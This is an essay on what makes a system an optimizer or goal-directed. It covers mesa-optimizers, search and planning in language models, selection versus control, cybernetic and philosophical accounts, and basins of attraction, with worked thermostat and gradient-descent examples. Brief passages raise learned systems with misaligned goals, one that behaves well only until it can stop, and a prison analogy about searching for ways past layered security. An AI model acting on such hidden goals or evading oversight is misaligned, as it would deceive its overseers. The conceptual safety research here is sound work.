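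Excluding a solver of this kind matters because it can be as effective as a searcher. If somebody gives it the wrong formula, it will find the best price for the wrong objective, and faster than the other two. We could broaden the definition to include any computation that starts from a represented objective and works out an output that scores high on it. That would include the solver and still exclude a program that only contains the number 50. The 2019 definition's exclusion of solvers may make little difference in practice, since few objectives are simple enough to solve by algebra and nobody has a formula for the best move in chess.

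### Stored answers and unused answers

For chess positions with only a few pieces left, programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and stored the best moves in tables. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays these positions perfectly without searching. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. Like the bottle cap, the table is an optimized system, and the program that filled it in was the optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) draws the same contrast. It describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that itself optimizes, for example by planning, instead of memorizing a good output for each situation, but it omits the condition that the objective be explicit.

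The difference between the two kinds of program matters when something changes. We can make the searching program try to lose by reversing its evaluation of positions, but we would have to recompute the whole table to get the same result from the other program. As long as nothing changes, the two are interchangeable, and a single program can even do both. If it stores its answers, it searches the first time it meets a position and looks up the answer the second time. It would be odd to say that it had stopped being an optimizer in between. Similarly, on AXRP, Filan took Hubinger's account to imply that someone who chooses a plan at the start of the year is still an optimizer while carrying it out. To get this result, we have to apply the definition to the system over a long period rather than to each decision separately.

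A chess program that runs its full search, discards the result and plays the first legal move in alphabetical order seems to meet the definition, because it has options, a search and an explicit objective. But its moves are no better than if it had never searched. The definition of a mesa-objective helps a little, because a mesa-objective is a criterion for choosing between outputs and the discarded search doesn't choose any. The definition of "optimizer" would need a similar requirement that the search affect what the system does.

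Establishing this in a neural network takes some work. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the network's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task needs no planning. Probes can also find information that the network doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen therefore insist on causal evidence, which comes from changing something inside the network and seeing whether the output changes.

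### Whether people qualify

The 2019 paper uses humans as its example of optimizers produced by another optimizer, evolution. In the post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argues that humans don't fit the paper's own definition. He thinks that a person usually considers at most three or four alternatives before acting, after heuristics have already done most of the selection. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain compares even these few against an explicit objective. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective function that people then try to maximize.

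Barnett's other example is a small neural network in a maze with chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn the reward. The network could simply follow the wall until a key comes into sight and then move towards it, even though an observer might think it searches for the action that will get it the most keys. It only really selects at the end, when it picks the action with the highest output, much as an image classifier picks a label. Yet this network could still go wrong in the way that worries Filan, by competently collecting keys when its programmer wanted something else.

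Several people replied that humans do sometimes search. One said the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served their aims, and another mentioned people trying to get out of debt. Barnett accepted that someone who lists the possible actions in a spreadsheet with their costs and picks the cheapest would count, but said he meant more typical behaviour, such as walking around or looking for food.

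A commenter answered with a story about a prison. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never does, although she would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and working out how to escape. If the prison has five layers of security and each is 90% reliable, it will hold Carol with a probability of 99.999%, because all five would have to fail by chance at once. Bob will look for a way to make them fail together. He may take longer than Alice, but as a security risk he is much more like her than like Carol. This seems right, and it suggests asking whether a system ever searches for ways to achieve some objective, instead of whether search explains everything it does.

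The word "explicit" is harder to defend. One commenter asked whether an objective stored in the connections of a neural network would count. Barnett replied that something is explicit if one could easily extract its content, and he predicted that extracting any coherent objective from a human brain would be very difficult. But how easy this is depends on the tools available. If better brain scanners could turn people into optimizers, being an optimizer would not be the purely mechanical fact that Filan has in mind.

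One of Hubinger's co-authors was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but thought it worth keeping the claim that any goals a trained system has may differ from the criterion by which training selected it. Shah suggested a broader idea, "malign generalization", in which a system in a new situation does something so bad that we would prefer it to fail completely. The co-author thought this was too general because it doesn't mention goals. Hubinger told Filan that humans clearly search and plan, but are a "relatively non-central" example of what he means.

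### What counts as searching

Wentworth divides optimization according to where the options are. Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want the one whose mass is closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. We can compare the rocks one at a time on a balance, keeping the best so far. Wentworth calls this search in the territory. Or we can weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, search the list with the same algorithm, and then take the winning rock from the pile. This is search in the map.

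Building the map takes effort, but we can reuse it to find the heaviest rock or a set of rocks with a given total mass. The map also introduces new sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a rock that we can't find again. Wentworth counts thermostats and water flowing downhill as search in the territory, and he argues that an objectively defined space of options exists only in a model. Evolution, for example, samples only a small part of the space of DNA sequences that it seems to search.

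The 2019 definition requires internal search, which fits searching a map better than comparing rocks in a pile. But "internal" depends on where we draw the boundary. If the system consists of a person, a balance and the pile, the rock-by-rock comparison takes place inside it. One commenter objected to Wentworth that a map is also a physical part of the territory, so the only difference is where the information is stored. Another said that the distinction doesn't explain what "search" means.

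NicholasKees and janus (2022) took up this problem in *Searching for Search*, while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They noticed that familiar examples of search tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to narrow down what remains. But not everyone agrees that evolution or gradient descent counts as search, and people often search quite differently. Someone planning a long journey notices that almost any plan will involve booking a flight and getting to an airport, and works on those smaller problems instead of imagining thousands of complete itineraries. A chess player may look for threats, since every good plan has to deal with them. In both cases, the person is considering constraints on a solution, which nobody would find by looking only for complete plans.

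Conjecture's researchers also measure optimization in bits and ask where the bits come from. Suppose a plan consists of ten yes-or-no decisions. There are 1024 possible plans, so finding the only one that works takes 10 bits. If we can work out that any successful plan must make four of the decisions in a particular way, only 64 plans remain, and we have gained 4 bits without testing any plans. Testing the 64 gives the other 6 bits. If constraints settled all ten decisions, there would be nothing left to test. The third theatre program does this when it sets the slope to zero, because the best price has to meet that constraint and only one price does. Methods seem to range continuously from testing every option to solving by algebra, with no obvious point where searching stops.

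Narrowing down possibilities isn't enough to count as search, because an image classifier also reduces an enormous number of possible pictures to a single label. *Searching for Search* puts more weight on general-purpose search, which can take on many different problems. The target of such a search has to be an input rather than built in. This requirement would sort some difficult cases fairly well, such as separating a table of chess moves, which has its target built in, from an algebra program that accepts any formula. However, the researchers don't know what form a target would take in a search that a network had learned, and they conclude that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Rubi Hudson went further in *searching for searching for search* (2024), calling the attempt to find search inside networks "conceptually fraught" and perhaps not worth pursuing.

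### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers avoid the word "search" and instead define planning in language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the next line, or it could choose "rabbit" early and write towards it.

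Nainani and colleagues call this planning if the model has an internal feature, a pattern in its activations, that meets two conditions. First, the feature must encode the later word, meaning it pushes the output towards that word. Second, if we suppress the feature at an early point and let the model continue, the next token and at least one token on the way to the planned word must change, and the planned word must disappear. If the feature encodes "rabbit" but affects the output only just before the word appears, the model is improvising. They also allow the answer "can't say", for instance when the planned word was already in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

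Hanna and Ameisen set two similar conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word later, and it must also cause the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and if its representation of "accountant" causes it to choose "an" over "a", it is planning. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" from the start, but it would write "is" for any capital, so it probably fails the second condition. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires both a forward and a backward effect for successful planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) has a weaker category for models in which a probe can merely detect information about the future word.

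These definitions are precise enough to test, and they handle the discarded chess search correctly because they require the plan to affect the output. But under them, a model that settled on "rabbit" without considering "habit" or any other rhyme would still be planning. They require neither a set of options nor an objective, so a planner in this sense need not be an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

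*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes to detect mesa-optimizers by measuring how close a system comes to an ideal agent that balances curiosity with control over its surroundings. The definition is formal, but it isn't clear that it captures what makes a system an optimizer. A chess program can search for checkmate without being curious or gaining control of anything beyond the board.

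Engineers who build optimizers on purpose have an easier task. *OptiCom* (2026) divides such a system into functions that include generating or changing candidates, evaluating them, remembering earlier results and deciding what to do next. It classifies each part by what the part does rather than by what its programmers called it, which would avoid the trap in Filan's maze program. But the scheme allows any unused function to be null, so it can be used to describe an optimizer but not to determine whether something is one.

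Another approach would be to prove that certain behaviour requires a certain structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* conjectures that a system which behaves like an agent probably has an agent's structure. The LessWrong forum's page *Agent-Structure Problem*, last edited in March 2026, adds that this structure usually involves search. If the conjecture were true, we could learn about the inside of a system by watching it. But Dovetail still describes it as "pre-formal", and the project behind *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (2024) was too short to find and prove a theorem.

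Checking for search may also miss some systems that steer the world. In a comment on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Flint imagined an agent that controls something by explicitly modeling the world and then explicitly searching for a plan. He claimed that if both processes are some kind of gradient descent, he could construct another agent that achieves the same control without taking the same explicit steps. If he is right, Filan's programmer could correctly report that her controller contains no search and still deploy something that steers the world as well as a searcher would.

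## Judging by feedback: thermostats and earlier accounts of goal-directed systems

A system that steers without searching usually relies on feedback: it senses the current state and acts to reduce the difference between that state and a target. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argued that people were using "optimizer" for two different kinds of process, which he called selection and control, and that the 2019 definition covered only selection.

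### Selection and control

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and evaluates it, then outputs a single candidate after many rounds. It can try any option at any time, trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A filter that accepts some things and rejects others is a weak form of selection, much less powerful than natural selection, because it makes only one pass instead of repeating.

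His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only one path, so it can't try a thousand and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns it can make later. Its sensors give it partial information along the way, but the full result comes only when it is too late to change anything.

This makes a controller hard to score. We can measure how well simulated annealing did by comparing its output with an option picked at random from the same list. But the missile's target is small only compared with flights that never happened, so we have to decide what would have happened otherwise. The baseline could be a missile with jammed fins, one that turns at random, or no missile at all. The objective also may not be represented anywhere in the missile, so we would have to infer one or choose one ourselves. Demski calls this situation "very subjective".

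Demski tried to make the distinction between selection and control more precise but kept finding exceptions. He first considered whether selection requires perfect feedback about each option. But the usual form of gradient descent has imperfect feedback and still seems to be selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He also considered whether a controller's choices must affect its later choices. His counterexample is a gambler facing a row of slot machines whose average payouts never change. No pull affects the next one, but Demski still regards this as control because the gambler keeps every win and loss. The example suggests a third test, whether every step counts or only the final result. But by that test evolution looks more like control, and Demski is sure that it is selection.

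He ended up "somewhat confused", and considered whether "selection" and "control" describe kinds of analysis instead of kinds of object. We can treat a chess program as selecting when we study how it searches through moves, and as controlling when we study how well it plays in a real game.

### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski orders five objects from essentially inanimate to clearly agent-like. The bottle cap comes first because it has no meaningful sensors or actuators and does its job very predictably.

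A thermostat adds a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting errors. Together these form a negative feedback loop, in which a change in temperature sets off a response that opposes it. Real thermostats represent the target temperature explicitly, but Demski points out that a similar device with many sensors and many ways of correcting errors might not represent the target in any single place.

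Plants are like this but more complex. They achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile adds a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. It probably calculates its course from a formula, although Demski isn't certain about real missiles. If so, it resembles the theatre program that found the best price by algebra, and it has no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it explicitly represents its target. The 2019 definition begins to apply only with the chess program, which adds search. Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere before that.

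The order reflects what is inside each object, not how well it controls things. A plant lacks the model that a missile has, but it copes with far more kinds of disturbance.

We can score a controller that contains a search by how well the search finds the options its own evaluation ranks highest, or by the results the controller achieves. A chess program that overvalues its knights may be excellent at finding the moves its evaluation ranks highest and still lose, which makes it a good selector and a poor controller. Demski thinks that people who mix up selection and control are confusing a map with the territory.

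The nesting also goes the other way, since a search often produces the controller. Engineers train a robot's controller in a simulation, and evolution tests genetic codes in the real world. A sophisticated search algorithm also contains something like a controller, which selects what to test next. Each selection matters because every test uses up computing time.

A learned system low on this ladder might be severely misaligned, but it couldn't plan to behave well only until it was able to stop doing so. Demski suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that would score bottle caps very low and thermostat-like systems high, whether or not those systems search.

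### A thermostat worked through

A small calculation shows what a measure of control power would have to detect. Let T be the temperature of a room, T_out the temperature outside and T* the setting on the thermostat. Suppose the room's temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + g(T* − T)

The first term is the heat that escapes through the walls, which is greater when the difference between inside and outside is greater. The second is the heating, which works harder the further the room is below the setting (and cools the room if it is above). Let k be 0.1 and g be 0.9 per hour, with the thermostat set to 20 degrees and an outside temperature of 0. The room stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

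T = (k × T_out + g × T*) / (k + g) = (0 + 18) / 1 = 18

At 18 degrees, the room loses 1.8 degrees an hour through the walls and gains 1.8 from the heater, so it settles there. It never settles at 20, because the heater would be off at that temperature. If the outside temperature falls to −10, the room settles at 17.

If an open window cools the room to 10 degrees, the room warms to about 15.1 degrees an hour after the window closes and to 17.6 after three hours. So 18 degrees is an attractor, and every starting temperature is in its basin.

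When g is 0, the heater is disconnected. The room still converges from every starting temperature, but more slowly, and it converges to the outside temperature, here 0 degrees. If we warm or cool it, it returns to 0, just as the heated room returns to 18. The two rooms differ in how they respond to a change outside. When the outside temperature falls by 10 degrees, the unheated room's resting temperature falls by 10, and the heated room's by 1.

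A third room has a heater that always supplies 1.8 degrees an hour and has no thermometer.

| | Settles at, when it is 0° outside | Settles at, when it is −10° outside |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 18° | 17° |
| Constant heater | 18° | 8° |
| No heater | 0° | −10° |

As long as it stays at 0 degrees outside, the thermostat and the constant heater hold the room at the same temperature with the same output. This is a simple case of Demski's problem with counterfactuals. The thermostat has made the room 18 degrees warmer than it would be with no heater, but it has achieved nothing that the constant heater wouldn't have. Its only advantage is how it would respond if the weather changed. The constant heater is more like the bottle cap, since somebody may have chosen its output to keep the room at 18 degrees, but it doesn't respond to anything.

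We can rewrite the first term of the equation as k(T_out − T), which has exactly the same form as the heating term. Mathematically, then, the walls are a controller with the outside temperature as their target. The unheated room even gets closer to its target than the thermostat does, because it ends up exactly at the outside temperature, while the thermostat misses its setting by two or three degrees. Yet hardly anyone would say that the walls have the goal of matching the outside temperature, so we need some reason beyond the equation to count the heater, but not the walls, as goal-directed.

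### Purpose as negative feedback

Philosophers and scientists were working on this problem long before anyone raised it about neural networks. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and that paper was central to the founding of cybernetics, which studied control in machines and living things together.

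Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, leaving aside the object's internal structure. They first distinguish active behaviour, where the object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, where the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. On their account, only active behaviour can be purposeful. This gives us a reason to exclude the walls, since the temperature difference itself drives the heat through them, whereas the heater burns fuel. But it excludes too much. They count a soaring bird as passive because the energy it uses stays in the air around it, so a bird that soared all the way home would not be behaving purposefully.

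Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. They admit that this is vague, but deny that it makes every machine purposeful. A clock was designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement leads to no final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful". This is nearly the distinction that Hubinger and colleagues later drew between a system's purpose and its goal.

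The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target control its behaviour through the remaining error. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require such signals at some time, but not necessarily during the action. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too quickly for anything it sees after it starts to correct the movement. If the fly moves, the frog misses, much as the constant heater fails when the weather changes.

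Feedback can also make things worse. If a machine that follows a light turns too far, it receives a stronger signal to turn back. If it then overshoots again, it may swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They also rank feedback systems by how much the systems predict. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where the source will go, a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both.

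Feedback explains purposeful behaviour by a present error, so a future goal doesn't have to cause it. But people also pursue things that don't exist. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) recount the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that someone looking for the Holy Grail can't receive any signals from it. A thermostat doesn't receive signals from 20 degrees either, but it can compare a thermometer reading with a stored number. The person looking for the Grail has no reading of how far away it is. Feedback can correct the steps of the search, such as walking to the next castle, but something else has to supply the goal.

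The biologist Ernst Mayr thought a process was goal-directed if an evolved program, such as instructions in an organism's genes, started it and specified its endpoint. As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Mayr thought negative feedback merely made the process more precise. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, and doesn't seem goal-directed. More recently, Barandiaran and Rama have argued in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that goal-directed behaviour must begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy, and end in success or in giving up coherently. Our thermostat only compensates, since it runs all the time and never finishes.

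### Directive correlation and stability

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) described goal-directed behaviour in terms of a pattern he called directive correlation. An earlier event affects both the action and the surroundings, and across a range of ways the event could have turned out, the two vary together so that the goal is still achieved. In our example, the event is a change in the weather and the goal is a room between 16 and 19 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, the thermostat's heater supplies 1.8 degrees an hour, and when it is −10, it supplies 2.7. Both combinations achieve the goal. If we swap the two heater outputs, the room settles at 27 degrees in the mild weather and at 8 in the cold. The constant heater shows no such correlation because its output doesn't vary.

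Directive correlation doesn't require feedback. A heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer could supply exactly enough heat for each outside temperature, but it wouldn't compensate for an open window, because it doesn't measure the room's temperature.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cyberneticist, treated adaptation as a kind of stability, in which an organism survives by keeping quantities such as its body temperature within limits. He also studied Sommerhoff's idea, and the journal index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* on ashby.info lists entries from 1958 and 1959 in which he rewrote it in the language of set theory, alongside entries on regulation. Stability alone doesn't solve the problem of the walls, since the unheated room is stable too.

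### The pendulum and the marble

Nagel tried to find what all goal-directed systems have in common. In his account, a system's behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

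A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points, and returns there if we push it. A pendulum with some friction does the same. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel admitted that if persistence and plasticity were enough, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be superfluous.

He answered by adding a condition, which Okasha traces to Sommerhoff and finds "somewhat obscure". The variables that control the system must be independent (or "orthogonal"), meaning that within certain limits any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems not to meet this condition, because its position in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back.

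Bedau asks which variables have to be independent, and finds a counterexample to each answer. If any two variables are enough, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature qualifies, because temperature and gravity affect it independently. But it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. If two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, as the kidneys and muscles do, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies too. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.

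Requiring whatever disturbs a system to be independent of whatever restores it would exclude pendulums, but it would also exclude every goal-directed system that works, because whatever compensates for a disturbance must depend on it. After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized Nagel's earlier position, Nagel replied with a better version, which requires the disturbance and the restoring process to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about.

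Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread apart and reduce the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the connection between spread and speed comes from how someone built the machine, not from a law of nature. Nagel said that if the connection were a law of nature, the engine would not count as goal-directed.

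Bedau answers that a bowl is a structure too. If we shatter it, nothing brings the marble back, so the balance between disturbing and restoring forces also depends on how the system is built. This objection may be weaker than it looks. Disconnecting the governor leaves the spread of its arms free to vary, but shattering the bowl removes the restoring force, so nothing is left to vary independently of the push.

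The same distinction gives us some reason to treat the heater differently from the walls. If we disconnect the thermometer, the heater can run at any output whatever the temperature of the room. We can't do that with the walls, because the flow of heat through them depends on the temperatures on either side. But thicker walls would reduce the flow, so the relation between temperature and flow also depends partly on how the house was built. Nagel's condition seems to identify a real difference in how easily we can change one part of a system independently of the others, but this difference is a matter of degree, and he wanted a sharp line.

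Defenders of Nagel's approach could instead require the causal connection between disturbance and response to be complicated. Bedau responds with a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, with a second pendulum attached to it, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connections are very complicated, but the device is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

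Bedau rejects the idea that a system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in its goal. There would then be no goal-directed systems without humans, and an undiscovered species would have no goals. Caring where the marble ends up doesn't give it a goal either. He proposes that the behaviour must benefit something. If an animal's organ of balance consisted of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the marble would move exactly as it does on a table, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because balance is good for the animal.

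Bedau's proposal explains why we treat the blood and the marble differently. It is much less useful for Filan's programmer, who worries about a controller that steers towards something that may benefit nobody. Bedau's condition implies that such a controller isn't really goal-directed, however effectively it steers, unless it has interests of its own.

Nagel wasn't sure that the distinction between goal-directed and other systems was objective. In a passage that appears in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He leaves open whether the modern distinction always reflects a difference in how systems are organized, and whether the same system might count as goal-directed or not, depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions. Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which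 processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against those judgements. Okasha also questions whether these judgements correspond to a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The biologist Daniel McShea has tried to make progress without a definition. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), he argues that food-seeking organisms, thermostats and torpedoes share an organization in which something moves within a larger structure. For a bacterium, that structure is the chemical gradient around its food, which directs it back after an error and lets it find its way from many starting points. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) emphasizes that his approach, known as field theory, requires no intention. A marble inside a bowl also seems to fit the description.

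With Jong Gwan Lee, McShea turned Nagel's two properties into numbers. Lee and McShea define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an organism makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the chance that a random move would do so. In open space along a line, R is one half. It can be higher near an obstacle, since a bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move towards food in the middle whether it senses the food or not. If every possible move leads towards the goal, R is 1 and persistence is undefined.

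To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. If starting 10 millimetres further away adds 25 millimetres to the path, the slope is 2.5 and the plasticity is 0.4. Perfectly direct routes give a plasticity of 1.

Persistence and plasticity don't always go together. Someone who always works towards a goal but does so inefficiently, in tiny zigzags, has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly drifts, but makes rapid progress on the rare occasions when she concentrates, has low persistence and high plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and may combine several partly independent properties.

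Lee and McShea applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with more of an attractive chemical at one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then turn in a random direction, and their straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded positions every half second, left out tracks shorter than two seconds, and divided the channel into bands within which conditions were roughly constant. Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, so about 52% of the moves were towards the chemical. The values differed at the two ends, probably because the recording there cut some tracks short.

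If we take each room's resting temperature as its goal, the heated room and the unheated one both score a perfect 1 for persistence and for plasticity. Every change brings the room closer to its goal, and the path is exactly as long as the starting distance. A bacterium scores far lower for persistence. We therefore can't use these measures to decide whether the marble is goal-directed. This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed and set no minimum score.

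### Optimization algorithms as controllers

Engineers have also run optimization algorithms as feedback controllers. Usually, they solve a problem on a computer with the data available and then carry out the answer. In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) instead connect the algorithm to the physical system, so that it receives measurements while it runs.

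We can apply their method to the room. Let u be the heater's output in degrees an hour. With k = 0.1, the room settles at T_out + 10u, so each extra unit of output eventually raises it by 10 degrees. Take ½(T − 20)² as the cost to minimize. Its slope with respect to u is 10(T − 20), so gradient descent changes the output at the rate

du/dt = −ε × 10(T − 20)

where ε is the gain, which plays the role of the step size. If T comes from a thermometer and not from a calculation, the algorithm is a thermostat. It is also more accurate than our original one, because the output keeps changing until the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The heater ends up supplying 2 degrees an hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is −10. The algorithm never needs to know the outside temperature. Hauswirth and colleagues show this for a general class of systems with an unknown constant disturbance: wherever the system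 comes to rest, the slope of the cost is zero, whatever the disturbance is.

Gradient descent was on the selection side of Demski's distinction, where only the final answer matters. Here the same rule is a controller, because every guess is an actual heater setting that affects the people in the room. Demski noted that an engineer would hesitate to train a network by gradient descent on a live website, since performance can get much worse before it improves.

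The physical system also affects where the algorithm ends up. If the gain is too high, the temperature in our room overshoots and swings back and forth, like the machine that follows a light. Hauswirth and colleagues give an example with the cost (y² − 1)², which has the same shape as the function in the square-root program and is lowest at 1 and −1. When gradient descent is run only as a calculation, it goes from their starting point to 1. When it controls a device that responds with some delay and oscillation, it may go to 1, go to −1 or diverge, depending on the gain. The same starting state can therefore be in the basin of one minimum in the calculation, but in the basin of the other, or of neither, when the algorithm controls a physical device.

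## Judging by convergence: basins of attraction and target sets

Feedback is one way to bring a system back to its target after something disturbs it. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint proposed a definition based only on whether the system comes back. Under this definition, a system can reach its target by feedback, by search or because gravity pulls it there, as long as it gets there from many starting points and despite some interference on the way.

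A commenter on Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* had already suggested something similar, using the example of a superintelligent bottle cap that would stay on its bottle in many more environments than an ordinary one. Environments are hard to count because there is no list of them. Flint looks at the configurations of a physical system instead.

### The definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set (the basin of attraction) to one in a smaller set (the target set), and that keeps moving toward the same target set when something disturbs it. Flint acknowledges that this is very close to the standard idea of a dynamical system with attractors. The target set may have a single member, such as the lowest point of a steep valley, or many, such as all the shapes a full-grown tree could have. If it has many, a disturbance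 can change which one the system reaches.

The system includes everything involved. A robot that moves a vase is not an optimizing system by itself, but the robot, the vase and the room together may be one. Flint drew on Garrabrant and Demski's work on embedded agency, which describes the difficulties of imagining an agent as separate from its world when both are made of the same physical material. Flint therefore starts with whole systems that evolve under the laws of physics, and only then asks whether some part of the system is doing the optimizing, which is often not the case.

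A bottle that is still full after ten dry months may have many bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, but Flint's test is whether it would fill up again if we took some of the water out.

Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when it leaves its basin, and describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin. In this view, people discover optimizing systems more than they design them. The world already contains countless basins, and someone who can push things into the right one can then stop intervening.

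### The square root of two

Flint's main example is the program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², stopping when the slope is smaller than 0.00000001. Suppose someone pauses it halfway with a debugger and replaces the current guess with another number. The program calculates the slope at the new guess and still reaches the root, though it may need more or fewer steps. In most software, such a change would do damage. A web server, for example, may crash or send the wrong page if an important variable is given an arbitrary value.

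We can work out how fast it recovers. If we multiply out the program's rule, with its step size of 0.001, it becomes

new x = x × (1.008 − 0.004x²)

The bracket equals 1 when x² = 2, so the program stays at the root once it arrives. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1.008 − 0.012x², which is 0.984 at the root. Each step therefore multiplies a small error by about 0.984, and 43 steps roughly halve it. If someone overwrites the guess with a number that is 0.01 too high, the error falls to about 0.005 after 43 steps and to about 0.00001 after 430. After a little over a thousand steps, the slope is small enough for the program to stop, with the guess less than a billionth away from the root.

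Flint's claim that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever" isn't quite right. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) calculated the exact basins for gradient descent on a function of the same shape, as the simplest case in a study of how neural networks train when the steps are not tiny. The results below are rescaled to fit Flint's program.

| First guess | What the program does |
|---|---|
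| Exactly 0 | Finds a slope of zero and stops at 0 |
| Between 0 and about 15.9 | Reaches √2 |
| Between about 15.9 and 22.4 | Jumps to a negative number, then almost always reaches one of the two roots |
| Above about 22.4 | Jumps back and forth across zero, further each time |

Negative guesses do the same in mirror image, so a small negative guess leads to −√2.

The limits come from the bracket in the formula. It reaches zero at x² = 252, where x is about 15.9, and is negative beyond that point, so a step changes the sign of the guess. At x² = 502, where x is about 22.4, the bracket reaches −1, and beyond that point each step also makes the guess larger in absolute value. From 10, the program moves to 6.08, then 5.23, and converges to the positive root. From 20, it jumps to −11.84 and converges to the negative root. From 22, it jumps to −20.4, then 13.5, and converges to the positive root.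 From 30, it jumps to −77.8, then 1802, and the guesses keep growing in absolute value until they are too large for the computer.

Near the rim, the basins of the two roots alternate in bands. First guesses between 15.9 and 21.0 lead to the negative root, those between 21.0 and 22.1 lead to the positive one, and the bands narrow towards 22.4. A guess that lands exactly on 0 gets stuck there. A small disturbance in this region can therefore change which root the program finds, even though every step inside the basin lowers the objective, as Hofmann's results imply for a step size this small.

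The program is still an optimizing system, because its basin is enormous compared with the two roots, but the target set has to include both of them. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program will return −1.41421, so it is less robust in reaching a particular root than in reaching one of the two.

The basin also depends on the step size. Making the steps ten times smaller moves the rim out to about 70.7, but the program then takes about ten times as long to recover near the root. With a step size above 0.125, the roots no longer attract nearby guesses. At 0.1375, for example, the guess can end up alternating between about 1.15 and 1.58, below and above the root. Larger steps can make it wander chaotically. The objective is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from the objective alone what the program converges on, or whether it converges.

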